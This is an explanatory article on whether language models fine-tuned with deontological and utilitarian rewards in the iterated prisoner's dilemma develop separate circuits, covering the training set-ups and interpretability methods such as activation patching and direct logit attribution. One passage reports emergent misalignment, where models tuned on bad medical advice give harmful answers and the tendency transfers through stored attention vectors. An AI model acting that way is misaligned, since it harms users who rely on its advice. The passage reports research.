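# Do language models trained toward deontological and utilitarian ethics develop separate internal circuits?

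## What the question means: two moral frameworks, one kind of network

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers can train a finished model further, a step called fine-tuning, to make it behave in a particular way. Some researchers have used fine-tuning to give models a moral policy. They have a model play a simple cooperation game repeatedly and set its rewards according to an ethical framework. One copy of the model loses points for breaking a rule, while another gains points when all the players do well. The copies can then come to choose differently, which is easy to see from their moves, but it is harder to see what has changed inside them. Training may have given each copy its own circuits, strengthened or weakened circuits they share, or connected the same parts in a new way.

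### Rules and outcomes

Deontology is a family of moral theories whose most familiar forms hold that some choices are wrong however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that a choice is right when it conforms to a moral norm, and that each person must obey the norm rather than maximise how often people in general obey it. Consequentialism, a rival family, assesses choices only by the states of affairs they bring about. Utilitarianism, its best-known member, identifies the good with happiness or welfare and, in the classic version, adds up everyone's share. The usual example for distinguishing the two approaches, which the encyclopedia also uses, is called Transplant. Five people in a hospital will die unless each gets a new organ, and their surgeon could save them all by killing a healthy person and sharing out the organs. If the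 killing has no other relevant effects, a utilitarian has to approve of it, while a deontologist who forbids killing the innocent has to reject it.

The two frameworks also treat the past differently, which matters more for repeated games than the surgery example does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a promise. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, and having made the promise doesn't matter in itself. The same contrast applies to the opponent's last move in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in a single round, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

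Here, a deontological agent is a model that researchers have fine-tuned with a penalty for breaking a rule, such as not defecting against someone who has just cooperated. A utilitarian agent is one they have fine-tuned with a reward equal to the total payoff of all players. If the opponent has just defected, the example rule allows either move, but the utilitarian reward can still favour cooperation. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The totals are then 6, 2 and 4, so cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does next.

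The philosophical names overstate how closely both agents, especially the deontological one, match the theories. A large enough gain can outweigh the penalty used to train the deontological agent, whereas a strict deontologist allows no such trade. Philosophers use the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that counts violations of rights as one more bad thing to minimise, and they class it as consequentialist. It is safest to read "deontological" and "utilitarian" here as labels for two training signals.

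### From a prompt to a choice

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). In the game, the prompt describes the situation and the previous moves, and the model outputs one of two action tokens, written here as "cooperate" and "defect".

For every token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the result as a plain sum. With x₀ for the vector of the original token and Δ₁ to Δ_L for what each of the L layers adds,

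x_final = x₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, transforms the information at those positions, and adds the weighted result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that weighting the tokens and transforming their information are separable operations, and that the heads in a layer work independently of one another. The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can combine and transform information already there but cannot fetch any from elsewhere. In the game, the opponent's last move is at a token in the middle of the prompt, while the model forms its choice at the last position. The move can therefore affect the choice only if at least one attention head carries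 it across, directly or in stages.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Only the logits for "cooperate" and "defect" matter in the game, so researchers use the logit difference, which is the first minus the second. At a difference of zero the two actions are equally likely, and at 2 the model is about seven times as likely to cooperate as to defect. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head or MLP directly added to this difference (direct logit attribution). They can also replace one part's output with its output from another run to see whether the choice changes (activation patching).

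### What fine-tuning changes

The behaviour of heads and MLPs depends on their weights, the numbers that training sets. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, draw the line that the rest of the subject needs: fine-tuning modifies the weights, and prompting modifies only the input. A common and cheap form of fine-tuning is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction beside it, the product of two thin matrices:

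W′ = W + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 correction holds about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. In the standard recipe, B starts at zero, so the adapted model computes exactly what the base model does until the first training step.

Two agents that researchers tune from one base model therefore start out as the same network. Training changes their weights in different ways but doesn't add or remove heads or layers. The fifth head of layer 12, for example, exists in both agents and started with the same weights in both, so it makes sense to compare the agents part by part. (Two models that start from different random weights can't be matched this way.) Because both agents have the same parts, they can have "separate circuits" only in the sense that their choices depend on different parts or connections.

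A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP layers, together with the connections between them, that jointly produce a given behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues add that it should be minimal, and both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Their standard example is a network of 26 attention heads that a language model uses to work out which of two people in a sentence should be named next as the recipient of something. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others copy the right name to the output.

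Connections belong in the definition because a head's output has no effect until a later component uses it. Elhage and colleagues show that the strength of the link between two layers, even distant ones, can be measured by multiplying the weights through which the earlier layer adds to the stream by the weights through which the later layer takes its input. They call these products virtual weights. Fine-tuning can change such a link while the model continues to use both layers.

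### Three possible answers

In a toy version of the game-playing model, only two parts matter. Head A carries the opponent's last move to the final position, and MLP B pushes the logit difference toward "cooperate".

On the separate-pathways view, training leads each agent to rely on its own components. For example, the deontological agent's choices might depend on attention head A and the utilitarian agent's on MLP B. Disabling head A would then disrupt the deontological agent's choices but barely affect the utilitarian agent's.

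If the circuit is shared, both agents use the same components and connections, but at different strengths. For example, information about a defection, passed on by head A, might lower the logit difference by 3 in the deontological agent and by 0.3 in the utilitarian one, while MLP B raises it in both.

On the rerouting view, the same components stay in use but the connections between them change. In the deontological agent, MLP B would take head A's output as input and push toward cooperation only after the opponent had cooperated. In the utilitarian agent, MLP B would not receive that input and would push toward cooperation equally whatever the opponent had done.

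All of these arrangements can produce the same behavior, in which the deontological agent cooperates with cooperators and may defect against defectors, while the utilitarian agent always cooperates. A record of moves, however long, therefore cannot show which arrangement is present. The distinction between separate and shared circuits is also a matter of degree. If training reduces a shared component's strength to zero in one agent, only the other agent still uses it, so researchers have to decide how close to zero the strength must be for the component to count as separate.

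### Two trained models, or one model asked twice

Discussions of moral reasoning in language models often conflate two questions. The first is whether two models trained on different rewards rely on different components. Researchers can give both models the same prompt, so any internal difference comes from the weights. The second is whether a single model uses different internal branches when the prompt asks for a duty-based answer than when it asks for an outcome-based one. Because the model's weights don't change, any internal difference comes from the prompt.

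Much of the published evidence comes from studies of a single model. *Where Paths Split* (2026), for instance, reports branch points inside a model where utilitarian and deontological reasoning diverge. To find attention heads that separate the frameworks, its experiments used one set of prompts asking whether an action is acceptable "from a deontological perspective" and another asking which of two situations is "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective". The first set calls for a verdict on an action and the second for a comparison of two situations, so a head that separates them might be tracking the form of the question rather than the ethical framework.

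*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) controlled the form more tightly. It paired each scenario with two questions, one citing a social rule and the other mentioning outcomes, and both ended by asking whether the action is acceptable. In three models, Shi found one direction in the residual stream that tracks the framing and a nearly independent one that tracks the verdict. But differences in wording are hard to remove completely. On freshly written questions, a keyword search identified the framing 75 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the classifier that used the model's internal activations. This is one reason Shi avoids the names of the moral theories, noting that such a model has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

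Even if a base model has two branches, training won't necessarily make each agent use its own branch. The reward in the game depends on moves, so training will strengthen whatever weights most readily produce high-reward moves, whether or not those weights have anything to do with how the model handles the word "duty". Conversely, a model that answers both kinds of moral question with one mechanism could still develop two under different rewards.

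Training can also change whether a model uses a distinction it already has. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. The moral framing of an event was already detectable in the pretrained model, but it had a causal effect on the model's judgment only after instruction tuning. Because they compared two stages of training, their study is closer to the question about pairs than a prompting experiment is, though neither stage rewarded a particular ethics.

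Prompting and training can also act on different parts of a network. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) ranked the attention heads of a small model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, by importance for an arithmetic task with a hidden shortcut. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's accuracy, yet only one of the six most important heads changed. When they instead left the weights alone and put 32 worked examples in the prompt, five of the six changed. If moral prompts had the same effect, a prompted model would show far more separation than a pair of trained ones. However, the result comes from one small, old model doing arithmetic, and worked examples differ from an instruction to reason about duty.

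Evidence from newer models suggests that prompting and fine-tuning can work in similar ways, at least for some behaviours. When a transformer processes a prompt, its attention layers store vectors for each token, which heads at later positions look up. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had an unmodified base model generate answers using the vectors stored by a LoRA-tuned version. Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred. Dispositions such as flattery and misalignment also transferred to a substantial degree. Misalignment here means a general tendency toward harmful answers, which can follow from training on bad advice in one narrow field. One model tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time. Its base model gave none on its own, but 4.8 per cent when it used the tuned model's stored vectors throughout. Skills such as converting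 sentences into a formal notation mostly did not transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that where a behaviour does transfer, fine-tuning may act like steering, changing the model's representation of the prompt so that it activates something the base model could already do. For such behaviours, studies of prompted models are a fair guide to where to look in trained ones.

A policy in the prisoner's dilemma could be a disposition or a skill. Any base model can already print "cooperate" or "defect", so a general leaning toward cooperation resembles a disposition. Making the choice depend on the opponent's previous move is closer to a skill, and the deontological agent needs that dependence more than the utilitarian one does.

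## How the agents are trained, and how far their behaviour differs

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained copies of one small language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each with a different reward. They studied only the copies' behaviour. Their training method still matters for any study of circuits, since two agents may look similar internally simply because they make the same choices.

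### The game as the model sees it

The base model was Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Its prompt describes a game against "another agent A" and includes each player's last move and a table of the payoffs. The model must then choose one of two actions. The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example.

Tennant and colleagues called cooperation "action1" and defection "action2", and never used the words "prisoner's dilemma", "cooperate" or "defect", because they wanted the model to work from the payoffs and not from textbook answers it had memorised. Each label is two tokens. If the split falls between the word and the digit, as seems likely, the model chooses between the actions at the second token, and a researcher would have to measure the logit difference between "1" and "2" there.

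The prompt also asks every agent which action it would take "in order to achieve the highest possible score in points", including agents whose reward did not depend on their own score. The moral agents therefore had to learn to act against the prompt's wording, and they may all have learned to do that in the same way.

Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small, and they added a penalty to discourage the model's token probabilities from drifting far from the original's. They trained only a rank-64 LoRA adapter, with about 5 per cent as many parameters as the full model.

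Each of the 1,000 training episodes began with a random pair of previous moves. The model then played a batch of rounds, and PPO updated the adapter. In the main experiments, the model played five rounds per episode against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move, so an agent learned from about 5,000 moves. In a second set of experiments, two language models learned by playing against each other, with three rounds per episode. Tennant and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

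### Four rewards, worked through every state

Write M for the agent's points in the current round and O for the opponent's. The four main rewards are then:

Game (selfish): r = M

Deontological: r = −ξ if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated last time; otherwise r = 0

Utilitarian: r = M + O

Game + deontological: r = M − ξ if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated last time; otherwise r = M

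The penalty ξ is 3. Any answer other than the two permitted labels earns −6, whichever reward is in force.

The deontological reward depends on the opponent's previous move, while the game and utilitarian rewards depend on the opponent's current move. The table covers every combination, and each cell gives the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting.

| Opponent's last move | Opponent's present move | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game + deontological |
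|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 / 4 | 0 / −3 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 / 1 | 0 / −3 | 4 / 2 | 0 / −2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 2 | 0 / 1 |

The agent's own last move enters none of the formulas. Against tit-for-tat it still matters, because it determines the opponent's present move.

The incentive to cooperate is the first number in each cell minus the second. In every state, it is −1 for the selfish agent and +2 for the utilitarian agent, so the utilitarian agent has no reason to change its move based on the opponent's history. For the deontological agent, it is +3 after the opponent cooperates and 0 after the opponent defects. Only the mixed reward favours different moves in different states, with an incentive of +2 after cooperation and −1 after defection.

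The two purely moral rewards therefore never pull in opposite directions, and an agent that cooperates unconditionally earns the maximum under both.

This agreement depends on the payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator raises the total only if mutual cooperation gives the pair more than a lone defection does, and cooperating with a defector raises it only if a lone defection gives the pair more than mutual defection does. Both conditions hold here, because the totals are 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defection and 2 for mutual defection, but either can fail in other prisoner's dilemmas. If the payoffs were 6, 5, 4 and 1 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defection would give a total of 7 and mutual defection would give 8, so a utilitarian agent facing a defector should also defect.

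### What the agents learned

The selfish agent learned to defect against tit-for-tat nearly 100 per cent of the time. This is a poor strategy over many rounds, because steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection soon earns only 1. Training seems to have reinforced each move based almost entirely on the reward from that round.

The deontological agent quickly learned not to defect against a cooperator, and followed this rule nearly 100 per cent of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward did not require this. A plausible explanation is that training raised the probability of "action1" after cooperation, and the increase carried over to cases after defection because nothing in the reward lowered it there. The utilitarian agent also reached mutual cooperation, but more slowly.

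The agent with the mixed reward also avoided defecting against cooperators, but cooperated only about half the time overall. A strict tit-for-tat player would cooperate at the same rate. Two such players who start from a random state either cooperate throughout, defect throughout or alternate, so each cooperates in half the rounds on average. Unlike the purely deontological agent, the mixed-reward agent had a reward that required it to use the opponent's last move.

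When two learning models played each other, the selfish and deontological agents behaved much as before, while the other two defected slightly more.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo selfish training. They trained agents on the game payoffs for 500 episodes, then switched to the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. The agents defected less after the switch, but during training they did not become as cooperative as agents given a moral reward from the start. Results varied especially widely with the utilitarian reward. In later tests, however, the retrained agents played much like the purely moral ones. Tennant and colleagues call this unlearning, meaning that the agent's priorities change, not that it loses knowledge. It is impossible to tell from such an agent's moves whether the selfish mechanism survives inside it.

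After training, the agents played an opponent that moved at random, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". The utilitarian agent cooperated essentially every time. The deontological agent still almost never defected against a cooperator, but it now mostly defected after the opponent defected, whereas in training it had generally preferred to cooperate. The change of opponent may explain part of this difference. A random opponent defects half the time, but an agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat meets hardly any defections after the opening moves, so its high overall rate of cooperation is weak evidence of how it responds to defection.

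### Similar behaviour can explain similar circuits

The two moral agents therefore make the same choice on prompts where the opponent has just cooperated, which are about half the prompts against a random opponent and nearly all of them against tit-for-tat. The simplest way to earn either reward is to raise the score of the cooperative label, and both agents may have learned only that. So even if the same attention heads and MLPs drive the choice in both agents on these prompts, that would not show that duty and utility share a circuit.

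The agents also resemble each other because they all learned the same answer format. The untuned Gemma model mostly failed to answer with a permitted label, and it did no better when Tennant and colleagues added a description of deontological or utilitarian values to the prompt. Every adapter therefore had to learn the format as well as which action to choose. Comparing each agent with the base model would show this shared change regardless of how training affected the moral part of the policy.

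The agents choose differently after the opponent defects, so prompts that include a defection are the natural place to look for separate circuits. On these prompts, only the deontological agent needs an attention head that carries the opponent's last move forward. Finding that such a head matters only in that agent would show that its policy depends on the opponent's last move and the utilitarian agent's does not. It would not show that the head is related to duty, because an agent trained to reciprocate without any moral penalty would need the same information.

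A reward's name also does not determine the policy a model learns. moralgym's model card (the description released with a model's weights) compares an adapter trained on Mistral-7B with a Gemma-2-2B model trained by the same recipe. The reward combined the rescaled game payoff with a penalty of 0.75 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, so it resembles the mixed reward above more than the purely deontological one. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the probability that each model cooperates.

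| Last round (agent, opponent) | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Defect, defect | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Gemma became a strict reciprocator and Mistral an almost unconditional cooperator. The reward favours Gemma's policy, because defecting after a defection incurs no penalty and always earns more points than cooperating. Mistral's policy gives up those points. Mistral was trained for only 70 steps, and the opponent had cooperated in 75 per cent of the invented histories, so the model had few chances to learn that defecting could earn more. Each model has only one set of figures, so chance variation between training runs could also explain some of the difference.

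The Mistral model's moves resemble those of Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent, although the model's reward contained a deontological penalty and no term for the opponent's payoff. A comparison of circuits that grouped models by the reward's label would put this model in the wrong group.

### Cooperation, or a preferred label?

The agents may also have learned to choose a particular label rather than to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues tested this by keeping the training labels but swapping their meanings, so that "action2" meant cooperate. The selfish agent then appeared highly moral because it kept choosing "action2", and the moral agents appeared less moral because they too kept choosing the label they had learned in training.

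Most changes to the order of the payoff table's rows or columns made little difference. But when both were reversed, the selfish agent appeared more cooperative than the moral ones, because it was picking whichever action now stood where "defect" used to stand.

A component that raises the logit for "cooperate" in these agents could therefore be raising the logit for the lower-numbered label, or for the action in a certain position in the table. One control is to train with the labels reversed from the start. Tennant and colleagues did this for the selfish agent, which again learned to defect nearly 100 per cent of the time. So the payoffs determine which label an agent learns to favour, though the trained agent may then rely on the label itself.

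Four other games tested whether the agents had learned their principles or only a habit. The most revealing is Iterated Defective Coordination, in which the players get 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate, and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, the players' combined score averages 1 point a round if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects. An agent that maximised the combined score would therefore defect, but the utilitarian agent kept cooperating.

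Tennant and colleagues measured such failures as moral regret, the largest moral reward an agent could have earned minus the moral reward it earned. The utilitarian agent had less utilitarian regret than the other agents in most of the games, but it did worse in the three that reward coordination, and worst in this one. The researchers suggest that it learned a bias toward cooperation because cooperation was always best in the training game, or that it could not take the opponent's previous move into account. The deontological agent followed its rule in the other games with very little regret. This was an easier test, because the rule refers only to moves and applies the same way whatever the payoffs. The utilitarian agent did about as well by the deontological standard because it never defected.

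The agents made similar choices whether the prompt gave the payoffs in a table or in sentences. When a story about two flatmates and their cleaning replaced the payoffs, the agents' choices became more random, though the moral agents still leaned toward cooperation and the selfish one toward defection.

The utilitarian agent's failure in Defective Coordination is the most serious of these results for the search for circuits. The agent's reward was a sum of payoffs, but its behaviour gives no sign that it adds payoffs up. A researcher might therefore find no mechanism inside it that computes total welfare, and that absence would reflect this training game rather than how language models handle utilitarian reasoning.

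### Other ways to train toward a framework

Training need not use rewards at all. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, worked out the best strategy in several economic games for two kinds of player and fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imitate the reasoning and the choices. One player is purely self-interested. The other, called *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Without the extra terms for envy and guilt that Lu and colleagues include in their general model, its utility is

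u = (1 − κ) · π(x, ŷ) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π is the player's own expected payoff, x is its strategy and ŷ is the strategy it expects from the other player. The second term is what the player would earn if the other player also used x, and κ sets its weight. At κ = 0 the player is purely selfish. The resulting model differs from the deontological agent defined here. Although the idea comes from Kant, a deontologist, the formula scores imagined outcomes and has no penalty for breaking a rule.

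Lu and colleagues also measured how GPT-4o played before any of this training. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated 98 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 2 per cent after a defection. The figures for human players were 31 and 6 per cent. The model already followed the rule against defecting on a cooperator, so training it with a deontological reward would have changed its play little. A small internal change in a deontological agent may therefore mean only that its base model already behaved that way.

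After fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues gave both models dilemmas about self-driving cars. Both endorsed saving the larger number of people, the answer usually called utilitarian, even though the *homo moralis* model was trained on a Kantian idea. But the selfish model became less willing to buy a car that saves the most lives when family members were on board, while the *homo moralis* model's preference held steady. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot compare the two models' components.

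An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, trained on written dilemmas instead of games and rewarded the reasoning as well as the choice. They started with 680 two-choice dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics standpoint. (Virtue ethics judges an action by the character it expresses.) Although the dilemmas were chosen for their ambiguity, the three standpoints led to different actions in only 171 of them, about a quarter, so the frameworks overlap here as well as in the prisoner's dilemma.

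An and Du kept only those 171 dilemmas, used 119 for training and held back 50 for testing. They used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, for each framework. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action its framework favoured, lost 1 for the other action and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

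Each copy received three scores for how closely its choices matched each framework, scaled to add up to 1. On the unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 in the copy trained for it. In the copy trained for deontology, the deontological score rose from 0.207 to a peak of 0.657 halfway through training and then fell back. Training for virtue ethics did not improve the starting score of 0.586. Because of the scaling, these scores are not percentages of choices, but the utilitarian and deontological copies clearly moved apart on dilemmas where the frameworks disagree.

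That makes them a better pair for comparing circuits than two agents that mostly cooperate. The drawback is that the reward for vocabulary taught each copy to write in its own set of terms, so components that differ between the copies might produce words such as "duty" or "welfare" without influencing the decision. Tennant and colleagues' agents don't have this problem because they answer with only a label.

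The choice of game also affects how far training carries over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that training on purely numerical games with explicit moral rewards reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when training used repeated public goods games, in which several players choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is one such game, so a circuit found in agents trained on it may govern little beyond how they play games of this kind.

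## How activation patching and direct logit attribution work

Because the game is narrow, researchers can write two prompts that differ only in the opponent's last move, so any difference between the model's responses must come from that move. Activation patching uses such a pair to find the components that pass the difference on. Direct logit attribution (DLA) needs only one prompt and calculates how much each component pushes the final scores toward one action or the other.

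### Patching one component

Take a deontological agent and two prompts. In the "clean" prompt the opponent has just cooperated, and in the "corrupted" prompt it has just defected. (The names are conventional, and there is nothing wrong with the corrupted prompt.) The standard procedure, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, takes three runs:

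1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of each component at each token position.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved clean one. The later layers then work as usual on the altered residual stream. Record the new logit difference.

The result is usually a fraction:

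recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch raises it by 1.5, half the 3.0 gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so recovery is 0.5. A component scores 0 if patching it changes nothing and 1 if patching it fully restores the clean result. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

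Gemma2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues trained, has 26 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each. A full sweep covers these 234 components, and researchers average it over many prompt pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting more coarsely, by replacing the whole residual stream at one layer and position. This must give a recovery of 1 at the token for the opponent's move before the first layer, because that token is the only difference between the prompts, and also at the final position after the last layer. In between, the effect shifts from the first of these positions to the second in the layers where attention heads transfer information about the move.

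The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models process damaged inputs, excluded every pair of prompts that differed in length. Matching lengths is easy with "action1" and "action2" because the labels differ only in a digit.

The recovery formula works badly for the utilitarian agent. An agent that cooperates whatever the opponent did might have a logit difference of 2.0 on the clean prompt and 1.9 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises the corrupted value by 0.05 would score 0.5 despite having almost no effect, so it is safer to report the change in logit difference as well.

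This pair of prompts also cannot show why the utilitarian agent cooperates. An MLP that pushes toward cooperation equally in both runs has the same output in both, so swapping the outputs changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but not those that make the answer a country.

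### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, called noising, copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give quite different results.

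Suppose an MLP pushes toward cooperation only if two heads both signal that the opponent cooperated. Restoring one head in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect, because the other still signals a defection, so denoising alone would miss both heads. Corrupting one head in the clean run (noising) stops the push. If a signal from either head were enough, denoising one head would bring the push back, but noising alone would miss both, because corrupting one leaves the other working.

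This could easily mislead a comparison between agents. If the deontological agent needed both heads and another agent could work with either one, a denoising sweep would find the heads in the second agent but not in the first. The two circuits would look separate even though they contain the same heads.

A component can also show high recovery without computing the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, because that saved output already reflects the head's effect in the clean run. Restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the answer if "Peace" is also missing from the corrupted prompt.

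### How the set-up changes the result

Early patching studies differed in how they corrupted prompts and how they measured the effect. In 2023 Zhang and Nanda showed that these choices can change which components look important. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaced a key phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and the other added random noise to the vectors for the same words. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

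Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states unlike anything in training, and they found some evidence for this in the earlier 26-head circuit that picks the right recipient's name. The heads that copy the name normally give it 0.58 of their attention on average, but under noise they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Replacing a name with another name left the heads working normally, so Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible.

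The results also depend on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name revealed only one of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the earlier names revealed all three in almost every version of the method. In the game, the circuit found may likewise differ depending on what is changed. Changing the opponent's last move traces how the model handles that move, changing a payoff traces how it uses the payoff table, and swapping the labels' meanings may show whether a component tracks cooperation or just "action1".

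Both papers recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of an answer. Raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the chance of cooperation from 50 to 88 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the chance only from 98 to just under 100 per cent. Probability can also hide components that push against the right answer, because they can barely lower that answer's probability if corruption has already reduced it to almost nothing. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of two such heads using probability, but detected both using the logit difference.

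The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to make the two actions about equally likely, which moves the logit difference toward 0. In the worked example, going from −1.0 to 0 counts as a recovery of one third, even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the score of each answer separately.

The basic method has changed little since then. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, still teaches patching with two minimally different prompts and three runs.

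### Patching one connection

Path patching sends a change in a head's output directly to one later component, while ordinary patching sends it to all of them. To test the connection from head A to MLP B, researchers run the corrupted prompt and add A's clean output minus its corrupted output to B's input only. B's new output then continues through the model as usual.

Suppose patching all of head A raises the logit difference by 1.5, and patching only the connection from A to B raises it by 1.2. Most of A's effect then passes through B. The other 0.3 probably takes different routes, though the effects needn't add up exactly because the layers are nonlinear.

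Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also takes A's output as input and amplifies or cancels its effect. Testing the rerouting view requires detecting this kind of difference.

Testing every connection is difficult because Gemma2-2b-it has about 26,500 pairs of components in which one can feed into the other, even before counting token positions. Researchers usually narrow the search with ordinary patching first, so they may miss a connection between components that had little effect individually.

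### Splitting the logit difference into parts

DLA starts from the earlier sum for the final residual vector, x_final, and splits each layer's addition into the outputs of its heads and its MLP. We call the output of component i at the last position c_i, with the original token's vector as c₀.

Before calculating the logits, most current models normalise the final vector. They divide it by its root mean square, σ, and multiply each entry by a learned number called a gain. The logit for a token is then the dot product of the result with that token's unembedding vector, u. With g for the gains and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

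logit difference = (1/σ) · (g ⊙ x_final) · (u_cooperate − u_defect)

Replacing x_final with the sum gives each component its own share:

DLA of component i = (1/σ) · (g ⊙ c_i) · (u_cooperate − u_defect)

The shares add up to the full logit difference if σ is the value from the actual run. Normalising each component separately would give shares that don't add up to it, which is why McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold σ fixed when they derive the formula in *The Hydra Effect*.

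In a small example, each vector has two numbers, the gains are 1, the original token vector is zero, and the unembedding difference is (2, −4). The final vector is (7, 1), so σ = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (2, −4) | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, −1) | 8 | +1.6 |
| MLP B | (5, 1) | 6 | +1.2 |
| MLP C | (0, 1) | −4 | −0.8 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 10 | +2.0 |

Head A and MLP B push toward cooperation, and MLP C pushes toward defection.

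Now suppose a head writes (2, 1). The dot product of this vector with (2, −4) is 0, so the head's DLA is 0 even if a later MLP depends completely on its output. DLA measures only what McGrath and colleagues call the direct effect. The indirect effect runs through later components, and the total effect includes both. In their seven-billion-parameter model, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Components at earlier token positions have no direct effect, because the model computes the next-token logits only from the last position's vector.

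In the game, the head that carries the opponent's last move forward could easily have a direct logit attribution (DLA) near zero. Two agents could also have identical DLA scores even if their late components get their inputs in quite different ways. Using DLA for the last step and patching for the earlier steps addresses both problems. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) adds that DLA becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output.

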